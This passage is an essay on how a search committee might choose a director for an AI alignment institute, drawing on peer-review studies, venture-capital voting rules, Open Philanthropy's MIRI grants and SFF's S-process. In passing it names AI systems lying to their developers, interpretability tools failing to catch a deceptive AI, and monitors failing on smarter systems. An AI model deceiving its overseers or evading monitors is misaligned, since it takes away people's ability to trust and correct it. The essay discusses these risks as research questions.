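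The calculation also assumes that referees favour their own agenda, and the evidence on that is mixed. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied NIH review panels where some members had cited an applicant's earlier work, and so probably worked in a closely related area. Panels with such members were better at identifying applications that went on to earn many citations, but those members also favoured applications in their own area more than quality justified. Li concluded that the benefit of their expertise was at least as large as the harm from their bias. Excluding these reviewers would have lowered the average quality of funded projects by around 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017).

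This is a good reason not to replace alignment referees with neutral outsiders. It gives less reassurance that referees resist fashion, because Li measured quality by later citations. Members of an overcrowded subfield will still cite each other's papers, so a referee who overrates the whole subfield will look well informed by this measure.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found that specialists were harsher on work close to their own. They ran a real competition for research ideas about endocrine disease at an American medical school. It drew 150 short proposals, and 142 faculty members each scored 15 randomly assigned ones on a scale of 1 to 10. Evaluators did not know who had written a proposal or who else was judging it. To measure how close a proposal was to an evaluator's own work, the researchers compared its standard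 keywords with those on the evaluator's papers.

Evaluators whose expertise was furthest from a proposal scored it about one point higher than the closest evaluators did, which is a large gap given that scores had a standard deviation of 2.6. Ranking the proposals only by the closest evaluators' scores would have moved them an average of 32 places out of 150. Boudreau and his co-authors think the closest evaluators gave lower scores because experts notice more faults.

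The two results may be compatible. Li's reviewers knew whose application they were reading and could expect their own area to benefit from a grant, while Boudreau's evaluators weren't given names and had little to gain. A circuits researcher might also find more mistakes than anyone else in a colleague's circuits paper and still think circuits deserve an institute. In a director search the names are known and the stakes are much higher, so Li's setting is probably the closer match. But a committee should watch for Boudreau's pattern too. If specialists judge one finalist and generalists judge another because nobody else works on her subject, the committee will be comparing strict marks with lenient ones.

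### Marks for novelty

The same experiment tested how evaluators treat unusual ideas. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty by counting the pairs of its keywords that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of about 21 million biomedical papers. After adjusting for topic, the author's record and the proposal's format, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one.

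The team had background data only on the school's own researchers, so that number comes from the scores for their proposals, about a third of the total. Without any adjustments, the gap was 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The team argues that the adjustments remove differences in quality that had been hiding the penalty, and adding more adjustments generally made the estimate larger. This is plausible, but the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The team also could not rule out that very novel proposals really were worse on average.

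The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the more conventional ones, a little extra novelty raised the score. If alignment referees behave similarly, they will favour a candidate who applies an accepted method to a new model over one who thinks the field has misdescribed its problem. An institute could probably get more of the first kind of work without creating a directorship.

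### Why citations lag and bunch

Citation counts favour large agendas because their best-known papers can collect more citations, even if their average paper does not. Suppose every paper cites 20 others from its own agenda. The average paper then receives 20 citations, whether the agenda produces 50 papers a year or 500, because every reference in one paper is a citation for another. But the best-known paper can collect at most 50 citations a year in the small agenda and 500 in the large one, and committees tend to notice the people with the best-known papers.

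Growth also raises the average number of citations per paper. If an agenda doubles its output every year and authors cite only the previous year's papers, each paper receives an average of 40 citations instead of 20. A researcher who joined an agenda shortly before it grew rapidly will therefore look better than an equally good one who joined a stable field.

Unusual papers also take longer to gain readers. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, followed 661,643 papers from 2001 for 15 years. They called a paper novel if its reference list paired journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant fields. About 89% of papers had no new pairs. They classed the top 1% in each subject as "highly novel".

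Over the full 15 years, highly novel papers had 57% higher odds than ordinary ones of being among the most-cited 1%. An ordinary paper's chance is about 1%, so a highly novel paper's chance was still only roughly 1.6%. Highly novel papers also had 15% higher odds of ending up in the least-cited tenth. They were less likely than ordinary papers to be top-cited in the first two years after publication and pulled clearly ahead only from the fourth year, while moderately novel papers took nine years to do so.

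Most of the eventual success of highly novel papers came from other fields. Wang and colleagues found that these papers had 95% higher odds of being top-cited in other fields, but no significant advantage within their own field even after 15 years. A committee that wrote only to referees in the candidate's own field could therefore miss the people most likely to have found her work useful. The novel papers also appeared in journals with impact factors about 17% lower than those of the journals that published comparable papers.

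The study counted a new pairing of journals only if a later paper used it again within three years. This filters out trivial combinations but also some real failures, though Wang and his co-authors checked that their main results did not depend on the choice. Pairs of journals are also a poor measure of novelty in alignment, where researchers publish much of their work online. The delay in citations still matters, because many alignment candidates have been in the field for only a few years, and a committee may be reading their citation counts when those counts are least favourable to unusual work.

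### Choices that are easy to defend

Committee members have to explain their choice to people who can't judge the science, such as a founder, a board or a university. If a candidate with thousands of citations disappoints, they can say that anyone would have appointed her, but they would have to explain why they ignored the warnings about an obscure theorist who did. So a member might vote for the widely cited candidate even while privately thinking the theorist has the better chance of a breakthrough.

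Reviewers' fear of having to defend a failure is hard to measure, since people rarely put it in writing and a cautious vote looks the same as an honest preference for solid work. But the NIH panels that Azoulay and Greenblatt studied renewed risky grants less often, as one would expect if reviewers had this fear. A theorist can also lose when the committee isn't afraid. Members who disagree about her agenda may settle on citations or benchmark results because these are the only evidence that everyone can interpret.

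A founder who wants unusual appointments can reduce the pressure by agreeing beforehand that some of them will fail. The first failure will be embarrassing, and the founder would have to keep to the agreement afterwards.

### Early awards and the timing of money

A small early advantage can grow into a large one. In *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) compared Dutch researchers whose review scores fell just above or just below the cut-off for an early-career grant. The scores were nearly identical, so the two groups should have been about equally able. Yet over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much research funding as the losers, partly because the losers stopped applying for other grants.

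A committee choosing a director sees only the result of this process. One candidate might have a fellowship, two large grants and a group of ten, while another has a thin record after years on short contracts. Some of the gap may be due to one reviewer's mood a decade ago, or to the first panel's preference for a topic that was popular at the time. HHMI's 2013 appointments included ten people who already held its early-career awards. HHMI may have spotted them early, or its first award may have helped them win the second.

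The committee can partly correct for this by asking what each candidate did with the resources she had. A good result from someone working alone on a short contract is more impressive than the same result from a group of ten. But the committee can't correct for the people who gave up after a narrow loss, because they aren't among the candidates.

Which fashions an institution follows also depends on when it receives money. The Max Planck Society has no curriculum to teach and can move posts between fields. *Das Ringen um die Steuerbarkeit der MPG* argues that this flexibility more or less automatically left the Society over-represented in the fields that were fashionable during its two periods of strong growth. It attributes the Society's pattern of specialisms less to deliberate planning than to a degree of chance.

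This could happen without anyone chasing trends. An institution that suddenly has twenty posts to fill looks for outstanding people, and it finds most of them where talent has recently gathered. A rich new alignment institute that appointed all its directors in one year would be more exposed to this than the Society was, because it would have no departments from earlier periods.

### Candidates who adapt in advance

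Researchers can guess what committees like and choose their projects to match, years before any committee meets. In Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li asks whether a scientist who knows that NIH is biased against her field would put as much effort into good research or a good application. If she doesn't, her weaker record will later seem to justify the bias. A committee could then treat every applicant fairly and still find that the best ones all follow the popular agenda.

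A doctoral student in physics who wanted to work on alignment replied to *The Field of AI Alignment*, a 2024 essay on this problem. The student had no project in mind and was happy to be an underpaid assistant to someone with large theoretical ambitions. But the only route the student could see was to apply to MATS, a well-known training programme, and look for something interesting there. The student thought this would probably lead to the same convenient research as everyone else's.

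Established leaders may also discourage newcomers. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) examined the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the subfield, while researchers who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more. These newcomers drew on different literature, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. They had apparently been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still active.

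The result suggests that giving an institute to one agenda's best-known researcher may persuade people with other ideas about the same problem to work on something else. The committee will not see this drawback in any application. The result doesn't show that stars hold their fields back overall, since their own work was presumably one reason the subfields were worth entering.

### Wentworth's streetlight

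The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that these pressures have already shaped most of the field. He compares alignment researchers to the drunk in the old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. In Wentworth's view, the field rewards people for working on easy problems rather than those that could decide whether humanity survives.

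In Wentworth's main explanation, nobody has to judge badly. Two new researchers, Alice and Bob, each get a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when the evidence people can see is misleading. After a few months she realises that she is making no progress, and she moves into technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge the answer. He has some toy results and feels he is making progress, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. As this happens many times, the field fills with researchers like Bob. Wentworth points out that the mechanism would work in the same way if the easy problems were the right ones.

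He describes two more pressures. Newcomers who glimpse a hard problem see no way to start, shy away, and then find reasons to work on something easier. And the head of an AI company who wants to move fast tends to endorse the safety thinker whose views are easiest to reconcile with moving fast. That thinker's agenda then gets the company's money and prestige.

A search committee would meet Bob and never hear of Alice. To find her, it would have to ask about abandoned projects and count a clear explanation of why a problem is hard as an achievement. But Alice would still be a strange choice for director if she had no idea what to try next. Wentworth proposes recruiting people who can see how to start on such a problem. He thinks this takes roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, and he would like these people to form a community mostly separate from the present field.

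Other researchers objected to nearly every step. Leo Gao replied that most work in any field is poor and a few people do good work anyway. He also compared Wentworth with the language researchers who dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching and had to keep retreating as the networks improved. Wentworth answered that his complaint was about which work becomes popular, not how much of it is bad. In the same exchange, he conceded that interpretability was different, and that it might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have. This was a large concession, because interpretability was one of the most fashionable agendas.

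Another commenter thought Wentworth had no grounds for being so sure that Bob's work on debate was useless. A later reviewer wrote that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritising by tractability, and that most of the essay is a physics-minded theorist complaining that other people have different tastes. The criticism of his evidence is fair. Wentworth says he is assuming the field's failure rather than trying to prove it. But his account of Alice and Bob doesn't depend on that assumption, and it describes a real weakness in any process that judges people by steady output.

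His remedy has the same weakness as the process it would replace, because someone would still have to decide which physicists really have a foothold on the hard problems, and a separate community would supply its own referees.

### Wei Dai and problems that leaders can't see

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) makes the stronger claim that some good safety research may do harm. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, whether or not they can check the research on it. A politician can easily grasp that an AI system might lie to its developers, but would struggle to assess a theorem on the subject.

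Dai's argument runs as follows:

1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy a system while a problem they understand appears unsolved.
2. Solving that problem therefore removes an obstacle and brings deployment forward.
3. This leaves less time to solve the problems that leaders don't understand, and they will deploy the system whether or not anyone has solved those.
4. So work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value, and the most valuable work is making obscure problems legible.

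*Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, his list of examples, includes the worry that AI systems will need to be good at philosophy before people can safely rely on them for safety research.

The argument depends heavily on its first step. One commenter doubted that step, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok had called itself MechaHitler. If leaders deploy systems despite problems that everyone can see, solving those problems is useful and doesn't speed up deployment. Dai also gives a reply that he attributes to Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. Work on a legible problem, such as making present models follow instructions, may be a necessary step towards solving a less legible one, such as aligning much more capable systems.

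The same sceptical commenter suspected that many neglected problems are neglected for good reason, and warned that Dai's advice could draw scarce talent away from urgent work. Dai's list helps readers judge whether a particular problem is neglected for good reason, but it can't show how often obscure problems are important.

Dai observes that problems obscure to policymakers are often obscure to researchers and funders too. This is useful even to a committee that doesn't believe legible research is harmful. Its members belong to the same circles, so they will probably share some of the same blind spots. They could ask each finalist to name an important problem that the committee would struggle to recognise as important. A candidate who can make strangers see such a problem in twenty minutes has shown a skill that a director needs. By Dai's reasoning, helping people see a problem they had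 missed may be worth more than solving one they already knew about.

### Sparse autoencoders, 2023 to 2026

Fashions in interpretability research have changed quickly in recent years. To build a sparse autoencoder, researchers train one neural network to reconstruct the activity of another from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally each feature stands for something recognisable, such as a place or a tone of voice.

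In 2023, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* called mechanistic interpretability "probably the most broadly respected direction in the field". That October, researchers at Anthropic reported that a sparse autoencoder had split the activity of a small language model into thousands of features, most of which people could interpret. In May 2024 they used the same method to extract millions of features from a commercial model. Google DeepMind released a large free collection of sparse autoencoders that summer, and many newcomers to the field started with them. At the end of 2024, an organiser of the theory conference that Wentworth most admired still called sparse autoencoders exciting.

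Then, in March 2025, the Google DeepMind team published the negative results that led it to give sparse autoencoders lower priority. It had tried to use them to detect harmful intent in users' requests, and a much simpler method worked better. By 2026, most voters in CaML's forum poll doubted that interpretability tools in general would catch a deceptive AI, though its expert panel was divided.

About eighteen months passed between Anthropic's first report and DeepMind's retreat. An Arc investigator appointed in October 2023 would still have had more than six years of her term left when DeepMind retreated. A committee that had chosen her for her skill with sparse autoencoders might already have regretted it, and a committee meeting in 2026 might have rejected her for the same skill. Both would have given too much weight to one technique. Interpretability as a whole held up better, since the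 researchers O'Brien and colleagues surveyed that winter still rated testing and applying its methods highly.

The current disappointment with sparse autoencoders is no safer a guide than the earlier enthusiasm. They did badly at particular tasks, but someone may still find a use for them. Gao made a similar point about language models in his exchange with Wentworth. Many academics disliked GPT-2 when it came out in 2019, and hardly anyone noticed the paper showing how predictably such models improve with size.

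### When the popular candidate is the right one

The best thing about legible work is that people can find out it is wrong, as sparse autoencoders also show. DeepMind's researchers had a task, a measure of success and a simpler method to compare against, so they could test a technique they had invested in and then change course. A theory that is never tested by experiment can keep its admirers for decades. One of Wentworth's critics made this objection to agent foundations, arguing that it lacks reliable feedback to tell useful mathematics from the merely elegant. Work that can fail visibly is a safeguard for an institute that will leave its director alone for years.

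An agenda's popularity can also be evidence that it is promising. If a hundred researchers each looked at the options and sixty chose interpretability, a committee should take that into account. How much weight it deserves depends on how independently they chose. If most of them followed a famous supervisor, a training programme or a company's job advertisements, the sixty choices may reflect only three or four independent judgements. The committee can ask referees when they entered their agenda and what else they considered. A referee's choice is stronger evidence if they joined before the agenda was well funded, or left a rival agenda for it, than if they took the first job on offer.

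Much illegible work is illegible because it is confused. The highly novel papers in Wang's study were more likely to be among the least cited as well as the most cited, and a committee reading an obscure manuscript can't tell which group it belongs to. In another reply to Wentworth, a commenter observed that if good work can stay illegible for years, it is hard to know whom to fund, and had no solution.

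Announcing a preference for illegible work would make this worse, because candidates would adapt to that too, and writing obscurely is much easier than having a deep idea that is hard to explain. A committee interested in a theorist could instead ask her to make one part of her programme checkable before the interview, such as a lemma that an outside mathematician could verify or a small case where her theory and a rival's give different answers. If she can't do this for any part, the committee has little reason to prefer her to the other candidates whose work it doesn't understand.

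## How should a committee combine referees who disagree?

Even a committee with a fair mix of referees has to turn their conflicting opinions into one decision. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, had this problem in 2016, when it considered a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. MIRI worked mainly on agent foundations, and Open Philanthropy knew of few people clearly qualified to judge the work.

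### The review of MIRI

Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether solving MIRI's research problems would make advanced AI safer, and how much progress MIRI had made on them. MIRI picked five recent results for review. Four technical advisers (Christiano, Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic) reviewed four of these, with two advisers reading each one. Open Philanthropy also commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student, mainly to help judge MIRI's progress.

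The fifth result, logical induction, is a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone can prove or refute them. MIRI had not yet written it up, so Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, reviewed a presentation of it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the whole agenda. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

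The advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems was crucial. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if people built transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning. Some thought a version of the agenda could still be valuable, and Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic. Most reviewers found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. However, one paper impressed its outside reviewer, who thought few computer scientists could have written it, and another got very mixed reviews. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

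MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they would have too little time for discussion. If MIRI was right, the lukewarm reviews were only weak evidence against it. But any obscure group could make the same excuse, and Open Philanthropy did not see a better test.

Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years and gave it $500,000 instead. It admitted it could have made a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It had limited confidence in its own assessment, and it wanted some people in the field to think about how standard approaches could go wrong. It also credited MIRI with describing the problem of aligning AI with human values long before most people took an interest.

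A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* attributes the change largely to one very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction. The reviewer was interested in AI safety, and both the machine-learning community and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers considered this person an outstanding researcher. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was so excited about MIRI's work. It was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but was now more confident that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

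This was a reasonable way to use one enthusiastic opinion, since the enthusiast's reputation didn't depend on MIRI. But a funder that keeps consulting experts will eventually find an admirer for almost anything. Suppose an agenda is worthless, but each expert independently has a 10% chance of loving it. A funder that asks 12 experts has a 72% chance of finding at least one enthusiast, and one that asks 20 has an 88% chance. A committee that plans to give enthusiasm special weight should therefore decide beforehand how many referees to consult.

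According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a further $2.65 million over two years, an amount set by combining the judgements of a committee, and then $7.7 million in 2020. MIRI has since turned mainly to warning the public and policymakers about AI. Agent foundations research continues elsewhere on a small scale. For example, Longterm Wiki lists a 2025 grant of $79,000 to a network for researchers in the field.

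The grants don't show that the enthusiast was right, and no result in agent foundations has yet persuaded researchers in the other schools. The sceptics' main worry looks more justified than it did in 2016, because deep learning has produced all of today's leading AI systems. MIRI's leaders would presumably reply that theory is no less necessary and that the world is more dangerous as a result.

Open Philanthropy could also express its doubts through the size of the grant. A search committee must either appoint a candidate or not, so it needs a better idea of what its referees' disagreement means.

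### How consistent referees are in settled fields

Referees disagree a great deal even in sciences with an established paradigm. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) describes a recreation of NIH's review process in which 43 reviewers judged 25 applications. It found no agreement about the applications' quality. The result of a review seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research proposed.

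Reviewers disagreed partly because they used the scoring scale differently. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that individual reviewers scored consistently but differed in how they converted the number of weaknesses they found into a score. Two referees could find the same faults in a candidate's work, and one might give it a 7 and the other a 4.

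Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* notes that NIH had eventually funded every one of these applications. The reviewers were therefore trying to tell good proposals from excellent ones. This is harder than spotting bad ones, but a committee has to do the same with its finalists.

Other studies found more agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports that reviewers for a European fellowship scheme generally agreed closely, even before they discussed the proposals. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found moderate reliability, with averages between 0.50 and 0.65. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications, so it would be 1 if reviewers always agreed.

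Averaging several referees makes the result more reliable. If one referee's scores have reliability *r*, the average of *n* referees has reliability

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Hesselberg and colleagues cite a reliability of 0.26 for single reviewers at the Austrian Science Fund. At that level, five referees together would reach 0.64, and a committee would need nine to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. High reliability only means that another panel drawn from the same pool would probably produce similar scores. Those scores could still be wrong, even with twenty referees, if all of them were interpretability researchers judging a theorist.

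Replacing referees who habitually differ from their colleagues would not help much. In the Norwegian data, they accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, while much more depended on the particular application. Referees the funders had picked for their subject expertise disagreed slightly more than general panel members, although Hesselberg and colleagues had expected the opposite.

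Referees seem better at recognising weak work than at choosing the best. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed about whether an application deserved funding 81–82% of the time for the poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the time for the top ones. Part of the gap arose because the fundable scores covered a much narrower range, so a small difference in marks could change whether an application counted as fundable. Still, a committee can trust its referees more when they rule candidates out than when they rank those who remain.

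Panels that span several disciplines have partly solved a related problem. In *How Professors Think* (2009), the sociologist Michèle Lamont studied panels that award fellowships in the social sciences and humanities. The panellists disagreed about what good scholarship was, but they reached decisions they considered fair by following unwritten rules. They usually deferred to whichever colleague knew the subject and tried to judge each proposal by the standards of its own discipline.

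An alignment committee could borrow some of this. It should hold a theorist's proofs to the standards of mathematics and not mark her down for having no experiments. But the panellists could defer to a historian about history because they accepted that history was worth doing. If an alignment committee deferred to each specialist about their own agenda, such as agent foundations, the specialists would each approve their own agenda's candidates, and the committee would still have no way to choose between them.

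### Five referees and three candidates

Suppose each of five referees gives each of three finalists a score out of 10. Under the champion rule below, the committee appoints the finalist with the highest single score. Under the veto rule, it rejects any finalist who got 3 or less from even one referee.

| Candidate | Scores | Mean | Median | Highest score | Survives the veto? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
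| X | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7.0 | 7 | 7 | Yes |
| Y | 10, 9, 4, 3, 3 | 5.8 | 4 | 10 | No |
| Z | 8, 8, 8, 8, 2 | 6.8 | 8 | 8 | No |

X wins on the mean, Z on the median and Y under the champion rule, while the veto leaves only X. The evidence is the same in each case, so the choice of rule decides who gets the institute. The committee should base that choice on what the low scores mean.

Taking the mean makes sense if the referees use the scale the same way and a low score is as informative as a high one. Z loses to X because one referee gave her a 2. A 4 from that referee would have raised her mean to 7.2, and she would have won. Referees can give different marks for the same faults, so a committee that averages could be choosing its director based on one referee's marking style.

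Taking the median makes sense if a lone low score is probably a quirk. Z's median would be 8 even if her critic had given her zero. But the critic might be the only referee who checked her proofs and found a mistake, in which case the committee would be ignoring its most important evidence.

The median also gives poor protection against a pool of referees that leans towards one agenda, because when referees split into camps, replacing one of them can change the median a lot. Y's scores look like they came from two allies and three opponents. If the committee had replaced one opponent with another ally who gave her a 9, her median would have risen from 4 to 9, and she would have beaten Z.

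One referee's low score should veto a candidate if the referee has found something no strength could make up for, such as faked data or a record of mistreating students. Disbelief in the candidate's agenda shouldn't be enough, because anyone with an unusual programme will have at least one referee who doesn't believe in it, and a veto would then favour candidates who offend nobody.

Letting any one referee veto an applicant can exclude many of those the committee would otherwise have chosen. Fitzgerald and Ray (2025), in *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?*, had access to every score that judges at a large American startup accelerator gave over three years. If the accelerator had screened applicants by their lowest initial score, almost half of the companies it eventually invested in might not have reached the first interview.

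The champion rule makes sense if the low scores come from referees who can't see what is good about the candidate. This sometimes happens with new ideas, but supporters of mediocre candidates also believe that the critics are missing something.

A committee can avoid relying on one rule by asking each referee to score separately how well the candidate does research, how likely her agenda is to work, and how much the referee would want to know the result. Referees should also have to explain any very low score. The committee could then let a referee veto a candidate for a specific fault that someone else can check, and treat disbelief in her agenda as one opinion among several. If Z's critic found a false proof, a mathematician can confirm it within a few days, but if he merely thinks theory is useless, the other four scores should be enough to select her.

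### Champion rules in venture capital

Venture capitalists have more experience with champion rules than scientists do, because they make many risky bets and earn most of their returns from a few. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020), in *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, surveyed 55 of the largest American firms about how their partners vote, and 35 replied. For seed investments, the earliest stage, 60% let a single partner invest whatever the others thought. Another 30% let a single champion go ahead unless another partner vetoed it, which seldom happened. For the next stage, the share with a champion rule fell to 20%, and most firms wanted a majority or consensus.

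The same firms changed their rule as companies matured, so the difference can't come only from some firms being more daring. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues report in *Catching outliers*, a later version of the study, that the firms said they used a champion rule to catch outliers.

Malenko and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model. Each partner can assess one part of a company, such as its product or its market, and the company's value is the sum of the parts. The best rule depends on how extreme the parts can be. If two strangers have a combined height of four metres, both are probably tall, but if they have a combined fortune of a billion dollars, one of them probably has nearly all of it. When the value of each part is distributed like wealth, an extremely valuable company usually has one extraordinary part and several ordinary ones. Most partners will see nothing special in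 it, so a majority vote will reject it.

In their numerical example, five partners choose 25 investments. The chance that at least one investment returns ten times its cost or more is 55.7% under a champion rule, 20.2% under majority rule and 15% if the partners must be unanimous. An institute, however, usually chooses one director at a time. If each investment had an equal and independent chance of such a return, that chance would be about 3% under the champion rule and 1% under majority rule. A founder who used the champion rule to appoint one director would therefore roughly triple the chance of an extraordinary result, but would still probably not get one.

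There is less evidence from actual investments. Fitzgerald and Ray compared the startups that their firm chose by average score with those it would have chosen by highest single score, leaving out startups that both rules would have selected. The 48 chosen by average score were less likely to fail and raised money more often afterwards than the 63 that the other rule would have selected. There was some evidence that the 63 included more very large successes.

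The comparison has a weakness, because the firm invested in the 48 companies and not in the other 63. Its money and advice could have kept some of the 48 alive, in which case the average score was a less accurate predictor than it seems. The large successes among the champions' favourites are also more impressive, since those companies succeeded without the firm's help.

Whether the theory applies to alignment depends on what the referees are judging. In the model, a weak market reduces a company's value but not the value of its product. An alignment sceptic may have a more serious objection, for example that no monitor can work on an AI much smarter than itself. If that is true, the candidate's skill at designing monitors can't compensate, because the whole agenda depends on those monitors working.

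But a sceptic can be wrong, and a score from 1 to 10 can't show that one candidate might be worth 100 times as much as another. Suppose a breakthrough by Y would be worth 100 times what X will reliably produce. Y's two admirers give her a 10% chance of achieving it, and her three critics give her none. The average is 4%, so her expected value is four times X's, even though her average score is lower. The committee could ask referees separately how likely a success is and how much it would be worth.

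The numbers would be rough, and an admirer could justify choosing almost anyone by imagining a large enough success. So the committee should ask Y's critics as well as her admirers how valuable her success would be. A critic who expects her to fail but thinks success would transform the field makes a stronger case for her than an ally who expects modest progress.

### When the champion is a friend

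Malenko and colleagues found that a champion rule stops being the best choice if partners have strong private reasons to back pet projects. This problem is serious in alignment, where the most enthusiastic referee may be the candidate's former supervisor, a friend, or someone whose research agenda would gain money and students from the appointment.

Judges can favour people like themselves without being corrupt. Fitzgerald and Ray found that judges working alone scored startups 8–11% higher if they shared a founder's gender, ethnicity or university. These scores also predicted the startup's performance less well, so the judges did not seem to have special knowledge. The preference largely disappeared when the same judges interviewed founders together and discussed them afterwards.

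Discussion does not always help. Earlier research by Pier's group, described by Biocompare, found that discussion could widen the disagreement between different panels. Baig and colleagues studied researchers who agreed no more after talking than before. If everyone writes down a score and the reasons for it first, a committee can still use discussion to expose a weak reason for a high score. The committee can then see who changed their mind and whether they learned a fact or simply gave in.

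A committee that lets a candidate through on one member's support should require that member to justify it. She could submit a signed case before the final meeting that names the results that convinced her, explains what her colleagues have missed and lists her ties to the candidate. Someone who works on another research agenda should check the facts in it. The committee could also let each member champion only one candidate per search, which would discourage members from using that chance on a friend.

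The institute should probably not publish the champion's name. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* analyses committees whose members lose esteem if they vote for an innovation that fails. In the standard version of this model, experts can combine their knowledge well as long as the penalty isn't too large. If everyone could blame the champion for a failed institute, the champion might support X after all.

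A champion may be most useful earlier in the search. If one convinced reader can put an unusual candidate on the shortlist, a mistake wastes one interview. The same mistake at the final vote could waste years of an institute's budget, so the committee could reasonably require more support then, such as a champion plus a second member who disagrees with the agenda but wants to see it tried.

### Drawing lots among the finalists

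If referees can't tell the best candidates apart, the committee could pick one at random. Pier and her co-authors recommended a version of this for grants, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*, in which reviewers remove the weaker proposals and the rest enter a lottery. This fits the evidence that reviewers agree more about weak proposals than strong ones. A fashionable applicant also has no advantage over an unfashionable one in the final draw.

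A funder with many small grants loses little by awarding them by lottery. If one applicant in ten would produce something important, a funder who draws 100 from a large pool can expect about ten successes, and would almost never get none. A founder who draws one director from the same pool has a 90% chance of getting nothing important. Choosing by vote also gives the founder only one attempt, but the vote can use whatever the committee has learned from months of interviewing the finalists, reading their work and talking to their former students. A lottery would ignore that knowledge in the decision where it is most valuable.

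Finalists for a directorship are also less interchangeable than grant proposals. A lottery between a theorist and an interpretability researcher would leave the institute's research agenda to chance, and the winner would have to recruit staff who knew the committee hadn't chosen her over the other finalist. Committee members who disliked the theorist could fight harder to keep her off the shortlist, since a place on it would be worth more.

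Lotteries are more useful for choosing the referees. The committee could list everyone qualified to judge a candidate, sort them by research agenda and draw a fixed number at random from each agenda, so the chair couldn't pick referees with a result in mind. A lottery would also be a fair way to assign a few small junior groups among applicants the committee considers equally good.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's simulation

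The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants on behalf of the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, has a more elaborate way to combine opinions. It expects to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The money goes to several causes besides AI safety, including animal welfare and climate change. SFF calls its method the S-process, where the S stands for simulation. It works roughly like this:

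1. A speculator, someone trusted by Tallinn or an SFF adviser, approves an early grant to an applicant. This guarantees the application a place in the main round.
2. Evaluators called recommenders skim all the guaranteed applications and study some of them in detail.
3. Each recommender draws a curve for each application, showing how much good an extra dollar would do as the grant gets larger.
4. The recommenders discuss the applications over several meetings and adjust their curves.
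5. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct more of the money.
6. Software simulates where the money would go if the funder delegated different amounts to different people.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's “S-process” for making grant recommendations* explains that the funder has the final say. The curves for recommenders and funders come from the fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*.

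Y would probably do better under this process than under an average. If the funder trusts a recommender who admires her work, that recommender can direct some money to her even if the others would give her nothing. The process resembles a champion rule in which each champion has a limited budget. The funder also has to decide openly how much to trust each recommender, which most committees leave to seniority and force of personality.

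The curves are difficult to draw well. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a participant describes an experienced recommender whose first curves implied that no applicant could do any good with more than $1.7 million. The recommender changed them after the participant objected. The participant also thought some recommenders were poor choices and complained that everyone had to consider every application instead of dividing up the work.

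The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and its funders draw up the list of possible recommenders together, so the quality of the result depends heavily on whom they invite. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names nine of that year's 12 recommenders. The other three chose to remain anonymous, which may have made them more candid but prevented outsiders from checking their connections to the applicants. Two of the six recommenders on the main track, Soares and Malo Bourgon, work at MIRI, which Soares ran during the 2016 review. Their presence gave a minority view real influence, but it also meant that one organisation supplied a third of the track.

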